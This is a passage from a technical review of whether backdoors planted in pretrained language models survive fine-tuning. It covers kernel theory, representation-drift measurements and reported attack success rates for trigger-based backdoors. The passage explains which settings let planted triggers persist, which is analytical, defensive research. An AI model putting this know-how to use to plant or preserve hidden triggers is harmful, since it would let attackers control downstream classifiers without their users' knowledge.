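Five tasks consistently lacked kernel behaviour: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt templates used for these tasks were the cause. For TREC, which sorts questions by type, the template adds only a colon to the mask, which gives the model little information about the task. For MNLI and SNLI, the label word for neutral pairs is "Maybe", which is ungrammatical when placed between the two sentences. The QNLI template puts "Yes" or "No" after questions that often have no yes-or-no answer. The MPQA template puts "It was ____." after phrases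 of one or two words, though it was designed to follow a whole sentence.

These explanations fit the theory, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and the pretrained model's performance before fine-tuning doesn't predict well where kernel behaviour appears. On MNLI and SNLI, which have three classes, the pretrained model was right about half the time, yet kernel behaviour did not appear. On MRPC, kernel behaviour did appear, although the model's average error was 0.56, worse than an even guess. Malladi and colleagues describe the results on entailment tasks as a deeper mystery.

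The AG News results show that the training settings matter as well as the template. The kernel solved this task, which suggests that a very low learning rate would be enough. But the researchers chose the learning rate with the best validation accuracy, which was high enough to take Adam's training out of the kernel regime. Two users with the same model, data and template could therefore get different amounts of nonlinear change if they chose different learning rates.

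In their backdoor experiment, Xu and colleagues made ten passes over the training data, at the lowest of the three learning rates that Malladi and colleagues tried with Adam. With 32 training examples, Malladi and colleagues trained for up to about 1,000 steps of two to eight examples each, or 64 to 256 passes, and kept the best version of the model. By that comparison, the backdoor experiment was more likely to stay in the kernel regime, although it used the larger RoBERTa.

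However, the attack does not appear to depend on that regime. Malladi and colleagues also tested a null template, which adds no words. On SST-2, the kernel scored almost 10 points below fine-tuning with this template, but less than 1 point below it with "It was ____." Half of the templates in the backdoor experiment were null templates, and the attack's averages were so high that no single template can have scored below about 92%. This suggests that the backdoor worked even where the theoretical argument for small changes is weakest, although the any-trigger rule used for scoring was lenient.

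### What a new classification layer does to the features

A separate line of research explains the harm that a random new layer can do. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simple model that computes features $Bx$ from an input $x$ and then a score $v \cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ comes from pretraining and the vector $v$ is the new layer. With squared error, the gradient for $B$ on an example with correct score $y$ is

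$$2\,(v \cdot Bx - y)\; v\,x^{\top}.$$

Each update therefore moves the features along $v$, which starts in a random direction, by an amount that depends on the error. The update has no effect on an input $u$ at right angles to $x$, because $x^{\top}u = 0$. So fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of very different inputs. The new layer then learns to fit the changed features and predicts poorly from the others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

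Their remedy is to train the new layer first, with the rest of the model frozen, and then train everything. They tested it on image classifiers. Across ten test sets that differed from the training images, average accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.2% with training only the new layer, and 68.9% with the two-stage method. In one of these tasks, sorting photographs into 17 groups of animals, training the layer first reduced the average movement of the features by a factor of 17 to 19.

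*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) found the same effect in RoBERTa-base and identified a second cause. Training the new layer first reduces the initial error and also makes the class vectors much longer. On one entailment task, their norm rose from about 1 to 25. When the class vectors are longer, the same movement of the features changes the score more, so the features need to move less.

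Prompt-based fine-tuning also avoids the random start, because it begins with label-word vectors from pretraining. But the random start cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods. In their runs without a template, Malladi and colleagues trained the new layer before fine-tuning the rest, and the kernel still matched those runs less well than the runs with a template. The template must therefore contribute something beyond a good starting point for the final layer, perhaps because it takes the model's answer from a position that pretraining had prepared for that use.

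### Does the kernel account hold up in later work?

Some later research weakens the requirement that the kernel stay fixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes when large language models are fine-tuned, but that its direction stays very stable. If every entry in the kernel doubled, for example, the average relative change would be 100%, but each training example would still influence the same inputs in the same proportions. The large changes that Malladi and colleagues measured may therefore be less damaging to the theory than they look. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland (2024) checked a similar assumption and found that the relative influence of one example on other inputs remains roughly stable during fine-tuning.

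Theorists have also kept extending the kernel results from random to pretrained starting weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) describes this extension for fully connected networks. But kernel behaviour and feature learning are the ends of a continuum, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews work in which the scale of the initial weights determines where a network falls on it.

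A more direct objection is that nothing in ordinary fine-tuning forces the model to stay near its starting point. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that earlier researchers mostly assumed this closeness, and that Malladi and colleagues' own results show linearization failing in some cases. They add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the pretrained weights:

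$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

For squared error, they prove that the distance the weights can move by time $t$ is at most a constant times $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. This expression never exceeds $1/\lambda$, whereas without the penalty the corresponding bound grows in proportion to $t$. Too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the task. The result doesn't show that the weights stay close to their starting values in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, but a growing upper bound doesn't show that they move far either.

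The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compares published reasoning models with linear approximations around the models they were trained from. The KL divergence between a model and its approximation is zero when the two predict the same probabilities. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

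Supervised fine-tuning of this kind adds no new layer and keeps the pretraining task of predicting the next token, yet these two models ended up far from their linear approximations. Similarity to the pretraining task is therefore not enough to keep training in the kernel regime. The two models were trained much more heavily than a few-shot classifier, so they provide little evidence about training on 32 film reviews, but they are a reason not to assume that the few-shot result extends to longer training.

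### What the formula implies for triggered inputs

Malladi and colleagues did not study backdoors, but their update formula applies to any input, including one with a trigger. Let $x^*$ be a triggered input. Adding up the changes over all $T$ training steps gives

$$f(x^*;\theta_T) - f(x^*;\theta_0) \approx -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \chi_t\, K(x^*, x_t).$$

The training examples $x_t$ are all clean. Each one changes the output on a triggered input in proportion to the kernel similarity between the two inputs and to the model's error on $x_t$. Because $\chi$ has opposite signs for positive and negative examples, their effects cancel if the triggered input is equally similar to both kinds and the errors are about equal.

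Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of an ordinary positive review by 3, and a triggered input is one tenth as similar to every training example as that review is. The triggered input's score then rises by 0.3. If it was originally −5, it becomes −4.7 and the label stays negative, but if it was −0.1, it becomes 0.2 and the label changes to positive.

This reasoning doesn't require kernel behaviour over a single small step. Ren and Sutherland's version of the formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to language models, uses the kernel at the current step and leaves an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Kernel behaviour allows the pretrained kernel to be used in place of all the later ones.

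There is some reason to expect a low similarity between triggered and ordinary inputs. The gradient of a label word's score with respect to that word's vector is the mask embedding, so this part of the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs' mask embeddings. For a triggered input, the mask embedding is close to the target embedding, which the attacker chose without regard to ordinary text. It may well be nearly at right angles to ordinary mask embeddings, which would make this part of the kernel small. The prediction agrees with experiments, covered later, in which triggers unlike the training data lasted longer.

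But most of the kernel comes from the millions of weights in the lower layers, where a triggered review shares nearly all its words with ordinary reviews. Kumar and colleagues trained an image classifier on animals including black bears and sloth bears, and also tested it on related kinds it had not seen, such as brown bears and polar bears. In the simple linear model, the features of sufficiently unfamiliar inputs do not move, but in the real network, the features of the unfamiliar animals moved 89% as far as those of the familiar ones. The features of triggered reviews might also move nearly as far as those of ordinary reviews. Settling this would require computing the kernel between triggered and clean inputs in a backdoored model.

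Tomihari and Sato's analysis gives a similar formula for the representation itself. With the label-word vectors in place of their classification layer, the mask embedding of a triggered input moves in a two-class task by

$$h_T(x^*) - h_0(x^*) \approx \eta \sum_{i} \delta_i\, \Theta(x^*, x_i)\, w,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the signed error on training example $x_i$ (the opposite of $\chi$), $w$ is the difference between the label-word vectors, and $\Theta(x^*, x_i)$ is a matrix that converts a push on one input's embedding into a movement of the other's. They derived it for one pass through the data under kernel behaviour. The matrix can shrink each example's push along $w$, or turn it elsewhere, before it reaches the triggered input.

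The formula also shows that the mask embedding can move under kernel behaviour, since "fixed features" means only that the gradients stay the same. Malladi and colleagues' proof implies that each entry of the hidden representations stops moving in the infinite-width limit. But their experiments used a model of width 768 and measured only the kernel, which sums contributions from all 125 million weights. With two classes, the label-word vectors account for only 1,536 of those weights, so the mask embedding could shift considerably without changing the total much.

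## How much do representations change when they are measured?

Fine-tuning can move the mask embedding a long way even if the kernel theory holds, so the claim that the embedding hardly moves has to be tested by measurement. Researchers usually run the same inputs through a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the two sets of vectors. Most of these measurements cover conventional fine-tuning. They generally show the largest changes in the upper layers, but how large a change looks depends on the measure.

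### Three measures of similarity

Cosine similarity directly compares an input's vectors before and after fine-tuning. It is affected by any change in their direction but not in their length.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares how similar inputs are to each other in two models' representations. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of 5,000 tokens in the original model and again in the fine-tuned model. The RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, so it is 1 if every pair is exactly as similar as before.

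Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, also works on pairs. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each input's vector in the original model, after subtracting the average vector from every row, and let $Y$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. The tables $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$ then contain the dot product of every pair of inputs, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

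This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treating each table as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating all the representation vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it.

Suppose a model gives three inputs the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and fine-tuning rotates each by 90 degrees. The last two columns give the product with $w = (2, 1)$, the difference between the label-word vectors in the earlier two-dimensional example.

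| Vector before | Vector after | Cosine similarity | Product with $w$ before | Product with $w$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Each vector is at right angles to its old position, so the cosine similarity is 0, which suggests a complete change. But the rotation preserves the dot product of every pair of vectors, so $K$ and $L$ are identical, and the CKA and RSA scores are both 1. Two of the three labels still flipped because $w$ did not rotate with the vectors. If $w$ had rotated too, to (−1, 2), no label would have changed.

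A CKA near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor survives. The attacker chooses the target embedding in fixed coordinates, and the label-word vectors start from fixed values, so a rotation of the embeddings matters unless the label-word vectors rotate with them. Triggered embeddings also cluster around the target. Because CKA subtracts the average, computing it on triggered inputs alone would compare only the small scatter within that cluster and would not detect a shift of the whole cluster.

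Cosine similarity on triggered inputs is more relevant, because it compares each embedding with its own position before fine-tuning. It can still mislead, as the earlier two-dimensional examples showed. The most direct measure is the dot product of the mask embedding and the difference between the label-word vectors, computed with each model's own vectors. The drift studies below did not test triggered inputs, so they can only indicate how much movement to expect.

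### Conventional fine-tuning changes the upper layers most

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks and compared each layer with the original on sentences from Wikipedia. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). After training on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, the layers up to the seventh had changed little, but the later ones had changed sharply. Training the model to parse sentences changed it from layer four or five upwards.

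Most of the model did not need to change for MNLI. When the researchers froze the lower layers during training, accuracy did not fall significantly until the freezing reached the last two layers.

The last layer was particularly sensitive to the form of output that a task required. This favours the assumption behind the backdoor attacks, because if a new form of output causes much of the change in the last layer, a template should reduce that change. Merchant and colleagues did not test templates.

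The amount of change also depended on the kind of input. In the model trained on MNLI, the representations of MNLI sentence pairs changed much more than those of Wikipedia sentences, which resemble the pretraining text. The representations of triggered inputs could change like those of either group, because triggered inputs share most of their words with the user's ordinary inputs but have very different mask embeddings.

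*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) reported a more drastic change, using CKA to compare CLS vectors on 12 tasks. In RoBERTa-base and in ALBERT, a related model whose layers share their weights, the early layers stayed similar to the pretrained model, but the later layers did not resemble any pretrained layer. Removing the top four of RoBERTa's 12 layers after training on Yelp reviews lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.5%, so the answer was already available by layer eight. These results may not apply to the mask embedding because, unlike the CLS vector, it keeps its role from pretraining.

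How much the upper layers change depends partly on how change is defined. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped representations into clusters by label and measured the distances between the clusters. Even in the upper layers, the distances before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of more than 0.5, and they concluded that these layers change only "slightly". But the clusters themselves moved much further in the upper layers than in the lower ones. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the movements of the cluster centres spanned about 25 units along their main direction in layer 12, compared with about 4 in layer 2. The correlation doesn't register this kind of movement if the whole arrangement rotates, shifts or expands evenly. Zhou and Srikumar's conclusion therefore applies to how the labels are arranged relative to one another,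 and not to their position, which also matters for a backdoor with a fixed target embedding.

They also found that for four of their five tasks, BERT-base separated the labels well enough before fine-tuning for a linear classifier to tell them apart in the training data. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart, which weakens the argument that representations change little when they already separate the classes. A good template also gives the classes some separation before training, so training might likewise keep pushing the mask embeddings apart after the predictions are correct.

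Fine-tuning can also blur distinctions that the new task doesn't use. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, puts all prepositions into one class. After BERT was fine-tuned on this task, the clusters for 40 preposition functions had all moved closer to their nearest neighbours. A separate classifier's accuracy at recognising these functions fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. The victim's task doesn't use the difference between triggered and clean inputs either, so that difference could also shrink. But the loss for prepositions was modest, and a planted trigger separates inputs far more to begin with.

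*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to two models that generate text, GPT-2 and T5, and also tested BERT. On a standard collection of language tasks, CKA fell gradually in the early layers and more sharply in the later ones. BERT and GPT-2 changed least on RTE and WNLI, which have the smallest training sets in the collection. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on fewer examples changes representations less, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

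### Newer and larger models

In September 2026, Li, Sen and colleagues published a broader test, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They updated all the weights of four text-generating models: GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). They trained each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets per task and 9,900 to 36,000 training examples per dataset.

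Measured with CKA, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and task. The paper describes these changes as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9", which could mean either the similarity that remained or the amount lost. The models answered through the output layer that scores vocabulary words, so this study is closer to prompt-based fine-tuning than the BERT experiments with a classification layer are. Even with this pretraining form of output, the top layers changed more than the rest. However, even the smallest training set was about 300 times the size of a few-shot set of 32 reviews.

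Li and colleagues also compared attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The average KL divergence between the patterns before and after fine-tuning was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest that larger models already have richer features and need to change less. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models are from different generations and Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned for fewer passes over most of the datasets.

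Fine-tuning can change a small model's representations a great deal. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four models with 4 to 81 million weights, then fine-tuned them with a new answer layer to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. Similarity to the pretrained model, measured by CKA, fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers but stayed high in the early ones. The task required much of this change. In the largest model, full fine-tuning reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 65.8, compared with 44.7 when the researchers trained only the word vectors and the answer layer.

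The amount of drift also varies by task. *SliceFine* (2025) describes a method that trains only small slices of a model's weights. As the slices grew, CKA in the upper layers fell for SST-2 and for a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. It remained high on two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, even in the final layer. Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour on tasks including SST-2, so the same task can show near-linear training in one study and noticeable drift in another.

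*PRISM* (2026) found no common location for the drift during mid-training, a stage of further training between pretraining and the final adaptation of a large model. The researchers compared representations in three models, using 200 prompts from each of three sources. Granite-3.3 diverged most from its base model at the output layer, on mathematical problems. LLaMA-3.1 diverged most on ordinary web text, and Nemotron-H changed more broadly across its later middle layers. Mid-training involves much more training than fine-tuning on a few reviews, but these differences give reason to doubt that measurements on one model can predict the drift in another.

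### Representations also move when the weights are frozen

Prompt tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed, so one might expect it to preserve representations. Tu, Xiong and Zhou (2022), in *Prompt-Tuning Can Be Much Better Than Fine-Tuning on Cross-lingual Understanding*, tested this on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with about 560 million weights. They trained it on English data from MNLI or from PAWS, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences with many words in common are paraphrases. Then they took 1,000 PAWS sentence pairs in each of seven languages and compared each pair's CLS vector with the one from the original model. The average cosine similarities for English were:

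| Training data | After prompt tuning | After conventional fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 57.6% | 25.2% |
| MNLI | 32.2% | −16.9% |

Fine-tuning moved the vectors further than prompt tuning did, and the other six languages showed the same difference. But prompt tuning also moved them a good deal. Its cosine similarity of 57.6% corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, while fine-tuning's 32.2% corresponds to about 71 degrees. Tu and colleagues trained separate prompt vectors for every layer, not just for the input as Lester and colleagues did, so their prompts had more ways to affect the result.

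Prompt-based fine-tuning can change all the weights, like the method in the right-hand column, so the figures for prompt tuning are not evidence that prompt-based fine-tuning preserves representations.

The results also illustrate what CKA can miss. After prompt tuning on PAWS, the CLS vectors of unrelated inputs in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 88% to 89%. They had moved well away from where they started and all pointed in roughly the same direction. Part of that movement was probably common to all inputs, and CKA would miss that part because it subtracts the average.

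Methods that freeze the model's weights do not always cause less drift. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared prefix tuning with LoRA on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with three billion weights. Prefix tuning is a form of prompt tuning that adds trained vectors at every layer, while LoRA trains small matrices that alter the effect of the model's weights. At layer 18, CKA with the original model was 0.998 after LoRA. After prefix tuning, it was 0.880 with 16 vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. The number of weights a method can change is therefore a poor guide to how far the representations will move.

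### What prompt-based fine-tuning does to a model's behaviour

We found no study that measures representations before and after both prompt-based and conventional fine-tuning, using the same model and training data. This comparison would be the most direct test of whether a template reduces drift. However, an existing comparison of behaviour shows only a small advantage for the template.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) asked in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* whether fine-tuning destroys abilities the pretrained model already had. They used RoBERTa-large and followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues. They tested whether the model assumes that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words, a shortcut that models often learn in entailment tasks. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" contains every word of "The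 scientist resigned", but doesn't imply it. The HANS, Scramble and PAWS tests contain examples on which this shortcut fails.

The researchers tested the model with a template before fine-tuning, then after training it on 512 examples per class. The scores below are accuracies, except for QQP and PAWS, which use F1.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Conventional fine-tuning | Prompt-based, with a penalty on weight changes |
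|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 81.5 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| Scramble | 64.7 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 55.4 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning greatly improved performance on the ordinary tests but reduced it on all three challenge tests. It scored between 0.3 and 2.8 points above conventional fine-tuning on the challenge tests, so both methods removed most of the original model's advantage. On the HANS examples where one sentence only rearranges words from the other, accuracy fell below 10% when the right answer was "does not follow" and reached 100% when it was "follows".

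The last column provides some evidence about the cause. Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values, much like the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues later analysed. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points the model had lost on HANS, but lowered its MNLI score by 1.6 points. Ordinary prompt-based fine-tuning must therefore have moved the weights far enough to affect the model's behaviour. Freezing the lower layers instead gave mixed results. With the bottom 18 of 24 layers frozen, the model scored 61.6% on HANS but only 45.3% on Scramble, which is lower than with no freezing.

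Such changes can appear with very few examples. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) reports similar experiments on BERT, with separate scores for HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one. $K$ sets the size of the few-shot training set.

| Training data | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
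| $K = 16$ | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| $K = 32$ | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| $K = 512$ | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

At $K = 32$, BERT had gained less than five points on MNLI but had almost entirely adopted the shortcut. It mainly acquired a bias, and "forgetting" is too strong a word for this because BERT scored little better on HANS before training than the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa-large had somewhat more to lose, with an overall HANS score of 62.6%.

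A model can also stop using information that its representations still contain. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to extract grammatical information from BERT's representations before and after conventional fine-tuning, and the classifiers' scores mostly fell by 0.5 to 2 points. The researchers suggest that fine-tuned models keep much of their knowledge of grammar but don't always apply it. A trigger could likewise stop changing the label while lower layers still respond to it, and testing only the final predictions would miss that response.

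The HANS results matter for backdoors because fine-tuning changed the model's answers to examples on which the shortcut fails, even though the training data contain few or no such examples. The change was a side effect of learning from other examples. A backdoor may therefore not survive fine-tuning even if its trigger is absent from the training data. However, fine-tuning strengthens the model's response to word overlap because overlap predicts the label in the training data. There is no comparable pressure to change the response to a trigger that never appears there, which favours the backdoor's survival.

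### How much of the change does the task need?

A fine-tuned model can change widely even if its new skill depends on very few weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of changes that would preserve what a model had learned. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts, then built a "grafted" model:

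$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

Here $\gamma$ contains a 1 or a 0 for every weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The grafted model takes the fine-tuned value wherever $\gamma$ is 1 and the pretrained value elsewhere. An optimisation procedure searched for a $\gamma$ that had very few 1s and kept the task error low.

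When training used 4,096 examples per class, grafting about 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights (fewer than 8,500) onto the pretrained model was enough to recover more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On SST-2, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 92.3%, and they gave the same answer on 95.3% of the test sentences. On QNLI, the grafted model scored 84.7%, compared with 88.0% for the fully fine-tuned one. With 64 examples per class, the SST-2 scores were 89.7% for the grafted model and 90.5% for the fully fine-tuned one.

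The grafted model is artificial, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning changes little. A victim deploys the fully fine-tuned model, which also includes the weight changes that grafting leaves out. Those changes affect its output. On SST-2, undoing them reduced the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 7.4% to 3.1%. Although the task hardly needs these changes, they could also affect how the model handles triggered inputs.

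Panigrahi and colleagues found equally small sets of weights after conventional fine-tuning with a layer on the CLS vector, so the result isn't specific to prompt-based fine-tuning. The optimiser made more difference than the template. Their main experiments used plain gradient descent. When they switched to AdamW, a common variant of Adam, small grafts no longer worked well until they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. A user who fine-tunes with AdamW and no such penalty can't assume that a few thousand weights account for the new skill.

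When only a few weights were kept, choosing those that had moved most also gave much worse grafts than the optimised choice. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch at the level of layers. They estimated the importance of each connection inside a fine-tuned model from how much its activation changed when they removed relevant information from the input, such as the sentiment words in a review, and how sensitive the output was to that activation. The 400 highest-ranked connections preserved at least 90% of the original performance. When they fed these connections activations from inputs with that information removed, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

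The important connections were concentrated in certain layers, but these were often not the layers where attention or representations changed most. Li and colleagues describe the size of a change and its importance as "only weakly correlated", but they give no coefficient. Measuring how much each layer changed is therefore a poor way to tell which of the model's functions fine-tuning has altered.

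They also found that fine-tuning a model on a new task generally reduced its performance on an old one, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. They repeated the fine-tuning with the shared components frozen in nine combinations of model and tasks. In all nine, performance on the old task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. A backdoor is also a function that the model performs, so its survival may depend more on whether the user's task alters the components that respond to the trigger than on the average change across the model.

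## Do backdoors also survive conventional fine-tuning, and what wears them away?

Backdoors planted in pretraining can also survive conventional fine-tuning, even though that method starts from a random classification layer and changes the model's representations a lot. Their survival in prompt-based classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a prompt keeps the model stable. How quickly backdoors wear away varies widely with the user's data, the learning rate, and whether the trigger is a word that matters for the task.

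### Results on full training sets

Zhang and colleagues made the small-change assumption before Xu and colleagues applied it to prompts. Zhang's group cited earlier studies for the view that fine-tuning changes a model's weights little, and reasoned that a backdoor would last if its trigger rarely occurred in the user's data. They expected the output for a triggered input to move somewhat during fine-tuning but stay close to the target embedding.

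They planted six rare triggers in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, then applied conventional fine-tuning on three full training sets: 67,349 sentences from SST-2, 12,380 texts for detecting toxic language, and 21,716 Enron emails for detecting spam. On SST-2 they made five passes at a learning rate of 0.00002. Counting repeats, they used about a thousand times as many training examples as Xu and colleagues did with 16 sentences per class, and twice the learning rate.

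| Task | Label the trigger produces | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| SST-2 | Negative | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| Toxic language | Toxic | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Toxic language | Not toxic | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Enron | Spam | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Enron | Not spam | 92.5% | 100.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. On SST-2, BERT scored 93.2% with the backdoor and 93.6% without it, and RoBERTa 95.5% and 95.4%.

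To score the attack, the researchers gave the classifier each trigger on its own and noted the label it predicted. They then inserted the trigger into test inputs that did not belong to that label and counted how many the classifier now gave that label. For each label they kept the best trigger's result, and they averaged over five runs with different random seeds. This measure is stricter than the any-trigger rule of Xu and colleagues, since triggers that picked one of two labels at random would score only about 50%. But it hides weak triggers. If three triggers produced "positive" and worked on 100%, 20% and 10% of inputs, the score for that label would be 100%.

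The averages also hide some failures. For BERT and the negative label, the average is 93.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, one of the five runs must have done much worse than the others, at roughly two thirds. BERT's results for "not toxic" and "not spam" follow the same pattern.

In conventional fine-tuning, the label that a trigger produced could change between runs because the class vectors start at random values. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the label-word vectors start at the same values every time, so a trigger's label should vary less.

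### How many copies of the trigger does a text need?

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, planted a similar backdoor but measured its effectiveness by the smallest number of trigger insertions that made the classifier assign the trigger's label to a text that did not have it. The best possible average for the attacker is 1. They argued that a success rate with a fixed number of triggers is not very informative, because one trigger often fails in a long text, while many copies will succeed in almost any short one.

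On BERT models fine-tuned with up to 8,000 examples, the average number of trigger insertions needed was 1.00 for SST-2, 1.30 for Amazon product reviews, 1.53 for the longer IMDB reviews and 5.02 for Enron emails. It was 6.17 for a second spam collection, whose texts average 884 words. The rest of the text therefore weakens the trigger's effect. Length explains only part of this, since the Enron emails are barely longer than the IMDB reviews but needed three times as many insertions.

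Shen and colleagues applied the same measure to the attack by Kurita and colleagues, which ties a trigger to a label rather than a vector. When planted with SST-2 data, that backdoor needed one trigger insertion on SST-2 but 6.27 on abusive tweets, although the texts are of similar length. The backdoor tied to a vector needed 1.14 on the tweets. This supports the idea that an attacker who doesn't know the user's task does better by targeting a representation than a label.

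The backdoor also worked in XLNet, BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT, where each of two triggers took an average of 1.00 to 3.13 insertions to flip the model's classification of an Amazon review. When the task was to label the names in a text, one trigger reduced BERT's accuracy on those names from 98.47% to zero.

Reaching every label was harder than reaching one. Over ten repetitions, eight triggers covered an average of 95% of the labels when there were four news topics, but 67.8% when there were nine categories of YouTube video. Du and colleagues tried to improve coverage by letting training choose the target vectors instead of picking them by hand. After conventional fine-tuning on SST-2, the three triggers produced their usual labels on 99.9% of inputs and between them covered both labels.

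### Later tests give conflicting results

The attack by Zhang and colleagues did much worse when Shen and colleagues tested it. They downloaded the backdoored model that Zhang's group had published, fine-tuned it, and inserted each trigger once at the start of a text. The six triggers succeeded on 31.0% of texts on average. Two copies that Shen's group trained did about as badly, at 30.6% and 36.1%, while the backdoor that Shen's group designed reached 78.3%.

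The scoring explains part of this disagreement. One of the six triggers in the published model worked on 98.7% of texts, while the other five worked on 6.5% to 29.8%. Counting only the best trigger for each label would have given a score of 98.7% for one label and left out most of the failures.

Scoring each label by its best trigger can't explain what Du and colleagues found, because they scored labels the same way. The original attack scored 100% and 93.0% on the two SST-2 labels, but their copy averaged only 7.0% for the same model and task, hardly above the 4.9% for a model with no backdoor. They trained their own copy, so the gap may come from how thoroughly each team planted the backdoor. Whatever the cause, the near-perfect results describe particular backdoored models, and a backdoor of the same design can disappear almost completely in ordinary fine-tuning.

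The design by Shen and colleagues has held up better, but here too the reports differ. When Wei and colleagues planted this backdoor in RoBERTa-base and fine-tuned the model on AG News, the attack's success rate declined gradually as they added training data. With 6,000 examples, the outputs for triggered inputs appeared far from the target vector in a t-SNE plot, though "far" is only a rough description because t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which full fine-tuning moved RoBERTa's output well away from the planted vector and the classifier recovered the correct label.

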